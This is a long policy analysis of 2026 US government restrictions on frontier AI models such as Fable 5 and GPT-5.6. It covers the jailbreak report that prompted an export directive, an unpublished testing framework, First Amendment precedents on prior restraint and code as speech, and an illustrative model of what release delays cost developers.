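Mowshowitz replied on more technical grounds that narrow tests miss what makes Mythos unusual. A typical test checks whether a model can find or exploit a particular flaw. Mythos's advantage is in chaining such findings into a complete attack, and two models can score similarly on the separate steps while only one reliably completes the attack. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Mowshowitz added that capabilities had already improved substantially since the version AISI first tested.

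OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that he was right about the tests. Sol was competitive with the April version of Mythos on the ExploitBench benchmark and used about a third as many output tokens. Yet when OpenAI tried it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a working chain on its own. OpenAI gave no Mythos result for the browser test, so the two models can't be compared directly on it. Sol's results do show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still be weak at chaining.

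His reply therefore gives a decent reason for treating Mythos more strictly than GPT-5.5 in April, but a much weaker one for the directive of 12 June. The Amazon researchers had obtained individual flaws and one exploit. GPT-5.5 could match that sort of result, and the government left it on the market. An official could answer that a hole in the safeguards matters more when the model is stronger. That principle is reasonable, though Anthropic says this hole did not lead to any of Mythos's special abilities. No official stated the principle as the rule, so a developer could not have known to prepare for it.

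### Retaliation, fear or inexperience

Many observers suspected revenge. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* in the libertarian magazine Reason, thought the directive looked like "payback" for Anthropic's earlier contract dispute with the Pentagon. In a preliminary ruling on the supply-chain designation, Judge Lin had already rejected "the Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing with it. The day after the directive, Hegseth posted that every passing day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out. In April, the White House had already asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took charge of CAISI, and some officials attributed this to the feud, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

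Brown also found it suspicious that the directive barred citizens of allied countries from using a supposedly dangerous model while formally leaving Americans free to use it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because export controls can only apply to foreigners, and officials may have expected Anthropic to cut off access for everyone.

GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that revenge was not the whole explanation. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and was on good terms with the administration, yet the government restricted its model two weeks after the Fable 5 order. Sacks denied any link to the earlier quarrel and said the purpose was to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon". The feud could still explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly. OpenAI received a request, kept about 20 customers and lost nothing it had already launched, whereas Anthropic reportedly had as little as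 ninety minutes to comply with an order that affected hundreds of millions of users. The comparison is imperfect, because the public already had Fable 5 and could have used the jailbreak that evening, and because officials say they asked Anthropic first.

Officials' security fears were plausibly sincere, given what Mythos could do, but fear alone does not explain why they acted on findings that older models could reproduce. Ball thought the officials also lacked competence. Judging a jailbreak requires working out what kind it is, what attacks it makes possible and how it compares with others. White House officials had little time, little technical background and, in Ball's words, "a set of political prejudices" about Anthropic. He compared them to a government that has never regulated medicines and bans a drug as soon as the first patients are hospitalized, while the manufacturer explains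 that some side effects are normal. He also thought Anthropic was naive to launch without explicit approval in the middle of a political fight.

The government had people at CAISI who knew how to judge a jailbreak. In the week before the directive, however, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the June order, and a new White House memo on national security left CAISI out of its discussion of AI threats. Some officials saw a struggle over who would control testing.

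Fear and inexperience are enough to explain why the government stepped in both times, and the feud probably made the first intervention rougher. This is a judgement, since nobody outside the government has seen the officials' reasoning. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the day after the directive, said it was hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. If the government had stated a standard, critics could have compared Fable 5 against it without discussing motives.

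### The case for discretion

Officials have some good reasons not to commit to a published rule. An official who learns that people may be able to turn a public model into a hacking tool cannot wait for a formal rulemaking. Publishing a test can also defeat it, because attackers learn what the government is worried about and developers can prepare their models to pass it. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, told Axios that labs might try to "game" regulatory benchmarks.

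The risks are also unfamiliar. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. A rule written in May might have been useless for judging Amazon's report in June. Simple rules also go out of date. Tech Policy Press gave the example of a threshold based on computing power, which appeals to officials because they can measure it before training begins. Developers can stay below the threshold as algorithms become more efficient, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with cheap fine-tuning. Any workable system would need someone with authority to change the criteria as the technology changes.

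These arguments justify some discretion, but less than the government took. Urgency can justify acting before explaining, but Lutnick kept the controls in place for 18 days and never published a detailed explanation. The Cato Institute (2026) accepted that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but saw no reason to hide basic definitions such as what counts as a covered model.

Unfamiliarity is the hardest objection to answer, but officials could at least have published provisional criteria. Anthropic drafted some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others within three weeks of the directive. These criteria would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because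 weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic is not a neutral author, since it had just lost its product for 18 days. The government might weigh the four measures differently, but the draft would still give both sides specific criteria to argue about.

Some people in the industry welcomed the government's involvement. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called it "actually super important" and asked only for a better balance between safety and access. Anthropic said on the night of the directive that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

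### Who was to blame for the improvisation

Mowshowitz blamed the people who had fought earlier legislation. He argued in May that a government that refuses to write reasonable rules in advance ends up doing "ad-hoc things in the heat of the moment" that are worse in every way. He recalled that opponents had denounced even preparatory measures as tyranny and had nearly driven the organisations that drafted model bills out of politics. Transformer made the same argument about the Mythos veto, saying that researchers had warned for years that models would become important to national security and Congress had not acted.

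Chilson and his colleagues put more of the blame on those who had raised the alarm. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post on his blog Out of Control after the Fable 5 directive, said no firm had done more than Anthropic to "whip up a panic" about frontier models. It noted that only days earlier Anthropic had called on governments to block or deter the deployment of models that could cause catastrophe. Thierer complained that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". Even so, he called the directive "truly outrageous", and Chilson's blog warned that unexplained orders would make every company slower to release new models. It also predicted that Anthropic would end up proposing formal licensing to replace such orders. On 30 June Anthropic did ask for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers, though even before the controls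 ended it had favoured a statutory power to block releases.

The order of events fits Mowshowitz's account better. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Sacks dismissed its warnings as crying wolf. The White House changed course once the model's abilities were hard to deny, and it restricted Fable 5 because of a report from Amazon. Anthropic's rhetoric may have made officials more nervous, but for years it had not been enough to make them act.

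Mowshowitz probably expects too much of legislation, though. Even if Congress had passed a sensible testing law in 2024, the Commerce Department would still have had its export control powers unless the law restricted them. The department used those powers ten days after the president signed an order setting up a different, voluntary process. A government that bypasses its own order may also bypass a testing law's procedures if another statute gives it a quicker way to act.

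### A framework that officials will not publish

The government's secrecy about testing began before the June order. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department took the details of the new CAISI agreements off its website within a week of announcing them on 5 May. White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished the order.

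The White House says agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies on the finished version and said they would not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define state-of-the-art or, according to Fortune (2026), a national security risk. A mixed group of administration officials runs the reviews, rather than a single agency.

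The benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, and officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". An official told The Next Web that the framework itself was unclassified, but "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Three companies helped to shape the framework for reviewing their own models and their competitors', which is the clearest support so far for the claim that unwritten or unpublished rules favour connected firms. Smaller labs told Fortune they feared that the framework would entrench "government-approved" closed models. Semafor reported that firms that officials had not briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining. In Semafor, Thierer called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The reported definition weakens the complaint somewhat, because it excludes open models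 and any developer well behind the leaders. A small company with a closed model that might be state-of-the-art is worse off, because it cannot look up whether the definition covers its model.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wanted the text, the terms of participation and the legal authority behind the reviews. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government said it would withhold all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal.

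One of those records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions to withhold it, the first of which protects classified information, but in August an official described the framework as unclassified. A few passages may be classified, or officials may have classified the document later, but the government also said it could not separate out and release any part of any record.

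In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including who has seen the framework, which models it covers, and whether a participating company may also share its model with foreign governments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out in September that participants do not have to announce that they took part and that nobody has to publish the results. It also reported that OpenAI had just submitted its Astra model for review and that Altman called the process "productive", which suggests that secret rules can be workable for a company that knows them.

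### How the May predictions fared

Chilson made the boldest forecast, and it was wrong in every way that mattered to developers. Responding to the New York Times story of 4 May, he wrote that it was "more likely that Disney disowns the sequel trilogy than that this happens", referring to the most recent Star Wars films. He was right if "this" meant a formal rule requiring approval before release, since no such rule exists. But the Times had described an executive order and a possible government review, and within a month Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review. By mid-June Chilson's own blog had published fears that the country was heading for something "far worse" than formal licensing.

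Ball's prediction was more accurate. He had described the Mythos veto as improvised licensing, and when Trump signed the June order, he predicted that it would create an involuntary licensing system. After the government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, he wrote that events had proved him correct. He was right that a developer needed permission in practice. The restrictions are weaker evidence that the order created that requirement, because the testing framework did not exist yet in June and the government used an unrelated law to stop Fable 5.

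| May prediction | Record by November |
|---|---|
| Mowshowitz: some form of review was "mostly a matter of time" | Correct, and sooner than most people expected |
| Mowshowitz: the government would by default implement it badly | Correct for Fable 5; less clearly so for GPT-5.6, which CAISI tested first |
| Abundance Institute: pre-approval would slow deployment and raise barriers to entry | Restrictions of 18 and 13 days; smaller labs complain of being kept in the dark |
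| Chilson: informal decisions favour insiders | Supported by the drafting of the framework, which three leading companies saw early |
| Mowshowitz: control over releases would become a tool of leverage and corruption | Unproven; OpenAI discussed a government stake during the review, with no known link |
| Platformer's critics: officials would use licensing for censorship | No known case |

Of the objections, the fear of censorship has the least evidence behind it so far. Every condition that Lutnick or Anthropic described concerned security, and Altman said OpenAI needed to be confident in its safety claims. But the public has not seen the concerns that reviewers raised about GPT-5.6 or the criteria they now apply, and it probably would not learn of a political demand unless the company that received it complained.

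## Whether the First Amendment forbids a permission requirement

Requiring permission to release an AI model can raise a First Amendment problem even if officials don't interfere with the model's opinions, because courts distrust any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. No court appears to have decided whether releasing a model counts as speech. The nearest precedents concern encryption programs, 3D-printable guns, films and park permits, and lawyers disagree about which is most similar.

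Under those precedents, Congress could probably write a testing law that survives a challenge, if the law covered only dangerous capabilities and gave developers published criteria, a firm deadline and quick access to a judge. The system that officials ran in June 2026 had no published criteria or deadline, and it gave developers little they could challenge in court. A judge would probably strike it down, but only after agreeing that the models were expression, which is the least certain step in the argument.

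### Who made the constitutional case in 2026

Thierer raised the objection within days of the New York Times story of 4 May. In a newsletter that the advocacy group Encode reposted, he said rules for communication technologies raise "special First Amendment concerns". He conceded that officials could probably regulate some aspects of a model's safety without affecting speech, but thought they might at some point infringe on it.

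The Cato Institute argued more broadly, in an essay of 9 May, that pre-approval could give the executive a "kill switch" over speech and innovation, to use for censorship and against companies with dissenting views, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026). After Fable 5 went offline in June, the institute stated that "AI tools are speech", because they reflect their developers' choices and give users new ways to express themselves. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, added that the risk of retaliation is especially high for a product that people use to create expressive content.

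The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had fought the encryption export rules of the 1990s and saw the same problem in the controls on Fable 5. Writing for the EFF in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) argued that code is still speech and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. They acknowledged that the cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations". Cato also allowed for some regulation, asking in its comments on a House bill that federal standards be content-neutral and suppress nothing beyond a short list of catastrophic harms.

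Some conservatives doubt that the First Amendment applies at all. The America First Policy Institute, writing about chatbots that had harmed children, asked who is supposed to be speaking when a machine produces the words. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) replies in more detail, arguing that a licensing system for model releases could be constitutional even if models count as speech. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosts the paper, and both writers favour restricting dangerous models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents the analysis as a starting point.

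### Is a model expression?

A court would first ask whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does not, as with building a car engine, the government can require a licence without having to pass any free speech test.

Daniel Bernstein, the Berkeley student who needed a licence to publish his encryption program, won again in 1999 before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The panel distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the translated version that a computer runs. It held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The panel expressly took no position on whether object code was protected, although Mark and Scher say it denied that protection. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never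 did, and the ruling binds nobody.

In Junger v. Daley (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Under the ruling, a judge considers what the code can do only when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

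The Third Circuit rejected that comparison in February 2026. Defense Distributed publishes files for printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to people without a manufacturer's licence. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, pointed out that code, unlike a musical score, can carry out a task merely because someone has written it. She held that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment. To decide whether the First Amendment covers code, a court must look at the code's technical nature, who is communicating with whom, how people use it, its purpose and what it conveys. The company lost because its complaint left out these details. In August it asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers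 code (Defense Distributed, 2026).

It is fairly well settled that some code is expression. How this applies to an AI model is conjecture, and it may apply differently to the model's weights, the service that customers use and the responses they get.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights. People don't discuss trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine, much as object code does. But researchers publish weights for others to study and modify, which is a kind of communication between specialists. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit presumed that even object code can convey information from one programmer to another. Under Krause's test, a university lab that released weights alongside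 its research could make this argument better than most companies could.

EFF's slogan that code is speech fits open-weight models better than the models the government restricted. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the weights of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 and only let customers send requests to the models on servers the companies controlled.

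For that kind of service, a developer would rely on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a Supreme Court case on Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argued that AI developers make similar choices when they pick training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, also used Moody to argue that laws aimed at language models should face the most demanding constitutional test.

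A social media company, however, decides what to do with existing posts, while a developer shapes a system whose individual answers no person has chosen. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes a related doubt from Justice Amy Coney Barrett in Moody. She asked whether a human being has "made an inherently expressive choice" when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. The developer's argument is even weaker for hacking help. Anthropic had built safeguards to stop Fable 5 from giving such help, so the company could hardly describe it as its own message.

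In the federal case Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Courthouse News reported that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.’s output is speech" because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. According to the Free Speech Center, she limited that point to the early stage of the case and let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. She therefore did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, though people sometimes cite the decision that way. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, noted that the case then settled without a definitive answer.

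The users' right may be the best ground for a challenge, because it avoids the question of who is speaking. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without deciding whether its foreign authors had any rights. Mark and Scher object that a sound, such as a tree falling, does not become speech because someone hears it. But they expect courts to protect much of the text that people use a model to write, as an extension of the user's own speech. Few judges would want to let the government ban chatbots that criticise the administration, which EFF warned in the Garcia case could happen if chatbot output had no protection.

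But besides writing text for people to read, a model like Mythos can run commands to break into a server, and the Second Circuit has held that communication with a computer is never protected speech. A court would probably find some protected expression in a general-purpose chatbot, at least through its users' rights, but none in its ability to break into a network. This is a prediction, because the only ruling directly about chatbot output comes from a trial court that declined to decide the question.

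### Hacking ability and opinions

If a model is expression, a court would apply one of two settled tests, depending on what the rule targets. A law that singles out particular subjects or opinions faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny. The government must then show an important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the restriction, but the restriction need not be the least restrictive option available.

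Montana recently lost under the stricter test. The state restricts AI-made images of candidates before elections, and part of the law's definition covers images meant to injure a candidate's reputation. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against a political committee that had mailed altered pictures of candidates with pride flags, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). She found that the law probably discriminated by viewpoint because it treated "identically deceptive media differently" depending on whether the message harmed or flattered a candidate (quoted in PJ Media's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, 2026). A rule that held back "woke" models would be a worse case of viewpoint discrimination.

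A law requiring testing of any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help looks different, because it would apply in the same way to a conservative model, a progressive one and one that never discusses politics. In Corley, the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing the DVD program because the ban targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas its code might convey. Krause, too, wrote that laws against spreading destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

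The line is less clear in practice because testers often judge a model by what it writes. If they fail it for explaining how to exploit a flaw, they are objecting to the content of its answer. Mark and Scher accept that a court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, especially to rules about instructions for biological weapons. They also mention the worry that compulsory safety training could accidentally shift a model's political leanings, since developers do not fully understand its side effects.

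The government could still win under strict scrutiny. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think the reasoning would extend to a model that helps dangerous users. The precedent is an imperfect match, though, because a hold on a model keeps it from everyone. The Court relied on the fact that the law covered only work done with or for the listed groups and left people free to speak independently.

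A permission requirement holds back a model's harmless output along with its dangerous output. A delay of a few weeks would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, because people could still use older models and every other means of expression. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would ask why officials did not simply have the developer block dangerous requests. The classifier that ended the Fable 5 dispute was such a measure.

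A neutral rule does not protect officials who use it to punish a critic. EFF told a court that the Pentagon had sanctioned Anthropic for publicly refusing to drop its limits on military use. Unlike the arguments above, a retaliation claim would not require Anthropic to prove that a model is speech, because its public statements plainly are. The company would still have to prove the motive, and for the June export directive, the government could cite its treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later as evidence against retaliation.

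### Near, the Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

The law is clearest where officials forbid a particular publication in advance. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. It held that the remedy for false accusations in print is ordinarily a lawsuit after publication. The Court left narrow exceptions, such as for wartime reports of troopship sailing dates.

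Forty years later the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three, saying in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the ban. Each justice also wrote separately. Lawyers usually quote Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

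The government met the burden once, before a trial judge. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren blocked it because he found that it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide. Months later a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court had reviewed Warren's reasoning.

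People who worry about frontier models make a claim much like Warren's, that a model spares an attacker time and skill. But in Warren's case nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb does, and the Atomic Energy Act restricted the information at issue and let the government seek an injunction. A judge in an AI case would have neither that certainty nor such a law. Several justices in the Pentagon Papers case thought it mattered that Congress had given the president no such power, and no current law clearly gives him power over model releases.

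The Fable 5 directive would almost certainly fail Stewart's test. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 could not have prevented damage that was otherwise sure to happen. The government would have had a better case against a general release of Mythos in April, when thousands of serious flaws were still unrepaired. But it would still have had to persuade a judge that attacks were practically certain, even though they depended on the choices of third parties.

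Stewart's test may not be the right one, however. Mark and Scher would reserve it for bans on particular publications and treat the review of new models as licensing, which courts judge mainly by its procedures. That is reasonable for a law that applies to every developer. The June directive is harder to classify because it named two products of one company, which made it look more like an order against a single newspaper.

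### Freedman's safeguards and a 30-day review

Freedman v. Maryland (1965) is the main case on licensing expression. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, and the Supreme Court threw out his conviction. The Court let states keep reviewing films in advance, but it required a censor who wanted to stop a film to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the judge's decision had to be brief and for a fixed time, and the judge had to decide promptly. Other cases, including ones on parades and newspaper racks, also require officials to apply definite standards.

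If Congress made the 30-day window in the June order compulsory and let officials refuse a release at the end of it, the current criteria could not serve as definite standards. The criteria are classified, so a company outside the process could not know whether it needed permission, and a judge would have little basis for reviewing a refusal. Congress could fix this by publishing the criteria and keeping secret only the test questions that would help attackers.

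A 30-day wait is probably short enough to satisfy the First Amendment. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance under which the city could take 50 to 57 days before a case reached a judge. Three years later it upheld customs seizures of obscene pictures by reading into the law a limit of 14 days for the government to go to court and 60 more for a decision. But a 30-day limit has to cover the entire wait. A compulsory version of the June order would therefore need two time limits that the order lacks, one on deciding whether a model is covered and one on the trusted partners' early access.

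Officials would find the duty to sue the hardest safeguard to accept. On 12 June the restriction took effect at once, and Anthropic would have had to sue and win to lift it. Under Freedman, the government would have to sue before the 30 days ran out or let the release go ahead. A plurality of the Court relaxed this duty in 1990 for the licensing of sex shops, partly because a business has a strong incentive to fight for its licence. A developer with a model worth billions has at least as strong an incentive, so a court might relax the duty here too.

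If officials kept using export controls, prompt judicial review would require a change in the law, because the export statute exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies. In 1999 the Bernstein panel objected that the encryption rules also offered no review in court, and that they gave officials boundless discretion and set no firm time limit. The opinion has no legal force, but no other appeals court has ruled on anything as similar to the Fable 5 directive.

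If a court regarded the review as content-neutral, the government would face the lighter test of Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002). Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and officials had 14 days to decide, extendable by another 14. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Freedman's procedures did not apply, because officials were managing the use of a park and did not judge what people would say there. The city therefore did not have to start a lawsuit or bear the burden of proof.

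The 28-day wait for a permit is a favorable precedent for a 30-day wait for a model. But the Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a judge review their decisions. Secret criteria would therefore probably fail under either case, so they are the weakest part of the present arrangement if models count as expression. If participation really is voluntary, neither case applies, because the government has not imposed a restraint.

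A law that only required developers to notify the government and publish safety information would not be a prior restraint, but it could still raise constitutional questions because it would compel them to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, described California's disclosure rules as an early test of how far states can go.

### Requests, threats and proof

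A government request can violate the First Amendment even if it isn't an order. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for the young. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer later visited to check what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, regardless of how the commission described it.

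The Court reaffirmed the rule unanimously in NRA v. Vullo (2024). The National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance and banking regulator, had told an insurer she would go easy on its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. Lower courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener and mentioned consequences, and whether the listener took the message as a threat.

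Kessler's remark in July about his bureau's tools for restricting models would help a developer on two of these points, since the bureau has power over developers and he mentioned consequences. The opposition in April to wider Mythos access is harder to judge because nobody has published what officials said to Anthropic. Both Supreme Court cases, though, concerned pressure against protected expression. If limiting a model's hacking ability by law does not abridge speech, limiting it through informal pressure does not violate the First Amendment either. FIRE, a free speech group, made a related argument that if courts decide chatbot output has no protection, officials will not need to apply pressure because they can dictate the output directly.

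Murthy v. Missouri (2024) shows how hard it can be to prove coercion. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts, and the users could not trace particular removals to particular officials or show that they were likely to be harmed again.

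Customers who lose access to a model would face the same difficulty if its developer said the delay was its own decision. The developer is better placed because it knows who called and what they asked for. OpenAI announced that it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which would settle the question of cause. But OpenAI chose to cooperate, and a developer that needs approval for its next model has little reason to sue over the last one. Cato proposed requiring officials to disclose such communications, with exceptions for classified and private information. Disclosure would give outsiders some of the evidence that the users in Murthy lacked.

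A developer that negotiates before suing may also weaken its case. Masnick and Gellis report on Techdirt that xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology. In September a judge ruled against Elon Musk's side, apparently in the same case. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) complained that the judge had used the plaintiff's delay of almost three months in suing as a reason not to treat the loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable. Suing quickly does not guarantee a ruling either, because the government may withdraw the restriction first, as it did with the Fable 5 controls a week after Legion went to court.

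## What a waiting period costs developers and their customers

A 30-day review could satisfy the First Amendment and still be expensive. The cost depends mostly on whether a developer's rivals have to wait too. If officials hold back one company while its competitors keep selling, that company can lose a large part of what its model will ever earn in that month, but each company loses far less if all of them wait equally long.

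### A few months at the front

Ball made the economic case against delay in a passage of his 26 June essay that Willison (2026) reprinted. He argued that developers spend enormous sums training a frontier model and earn back a significant fraction in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay therefore shortens "the narrow window that labs have to make their accounting work". He added that companies are building data centres on the assumption of a worldwide market, and that nobody is spending $100 billion on a data centre to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". Ball had a stake in the question, because he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

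Before the dispute, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. The company spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve its users, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Sevilla and colleagues therefore compared frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure".

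These estimates support Ball's claim that the window is short. They also suggest that GPT-5 did not pay for itself even without a government delay, although some of the research will have helped with later models. The $2 billion covers everything OpenAI sold in those months, including older models. If the government had delayed GPT-5 for one of the four months, most subscribers would presumably have kept paying, so OpenAI would have lost much less than a quarter of that profit.

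### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's monthly margin (its revenue minus the cost of running it) shrinks steadily from the planned release date. After t months the margin is e^(-kt) times its starting level, where k sets the speed of the decline. Rivals displace the model T months after the planned date, and from then on it earns nothing. They do so on their own schedule, whether or not the model came out on time. A delay of d months then costs the developer this share of the model's total margin:

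(1 - e^(-kd)) / (1 - e^(-kT))

The numerator is what the model would have earned in the d months it missed, and the denominator is what it would have earned in all T months. With k = 0.3 and T = 6, the margin falls by about 26% a month and rivals overtake the model after six months. A one-month delay takes up only a sixth of that time but costs 0.259 / 0.835, or about 31% of the total earnings, because the first month is the most profitable. A three-month delay costs about 71%.

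The length of the lead changes the result only moderately. A one-month delay costs 27% if rivals need a year to catch up and 37% if they need four months. The assumption that margins decline steadily is more doubtful. OpenAI's monthly revenue rose while GPT-5 led, from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion at the end of the year. If a model's margin grew by about 10% a month for six months, missing the first month would cost only 13%.

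The formula also leaves out what a developer earns from other products during the delay. Mowshowitz noted in *The Once and Future Fable 5* that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less advanced model, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were off the general market. The 31% is therefore best read as a high estimate of what a month's delay costs one company.

### When every rival waits too

If every leading developer has to wait a month, the rival that would have displaced the model after six months arrives after seven, and price competition also starts a month later. The developer still gets six months in the lead at the same margins, starting a month later. It loses only a month's interest on the income, about 0.8% at a rate of 10% a year.

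The table applies both versions to the waiting periods that people proposed or imposed in 2026, counting 30 days as a month.

| Waiting period | Days | Loss if only this developer waits | Loss if all rivals wait equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited to general release | 13 | 15% | 0.4% |
| Period the industry reportedly wanted | 14 | 16% | 0.4% |
| Executive Order 14409, government access only | 30 | 31% | 0.8% |
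| The same, plus three weeks for trusted partners | 51 | 48% | 1.4% |
| Leaked draft of the order | 90 | 71% | 2.5% |

The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that industry leaders had pressed for the 14-day window. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* quotes Ball calling the cut from 90 days to 30 "a very small" concession compared with what Trump's remarks had led him to expect. A shorter window does little to address his main worry, licensing, but for a developer that waits while others do not, the cut prevents more than half of the possible loss.

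A wait that covers only American companies is more harmful than the last column suggests, because Chinese developers would keep launching on their own schedule. If they push margins down as fast as before, while the American rival that would displace an American developer's model arrives a month late, that developer loses 1 - e^(-kd), or 26%.

Delays do not add up from one model to the next if research continues in the meantime. Mowshowitz argued in late June in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* that OpenAI would work on the successor to GPT-5.6 on the same schedule as before, so a standard review would leave every company "a fixed amount behind where they would otherwise be". He estimated the American lead over China at about nine months and thought it would still be tolerable if a two-month process reduced it to seven. A shorter lead would leave a much smaller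 margin for error, and Axios reported around the same time that Chinese systems had already caught up on cybersecurity in two evaluations.

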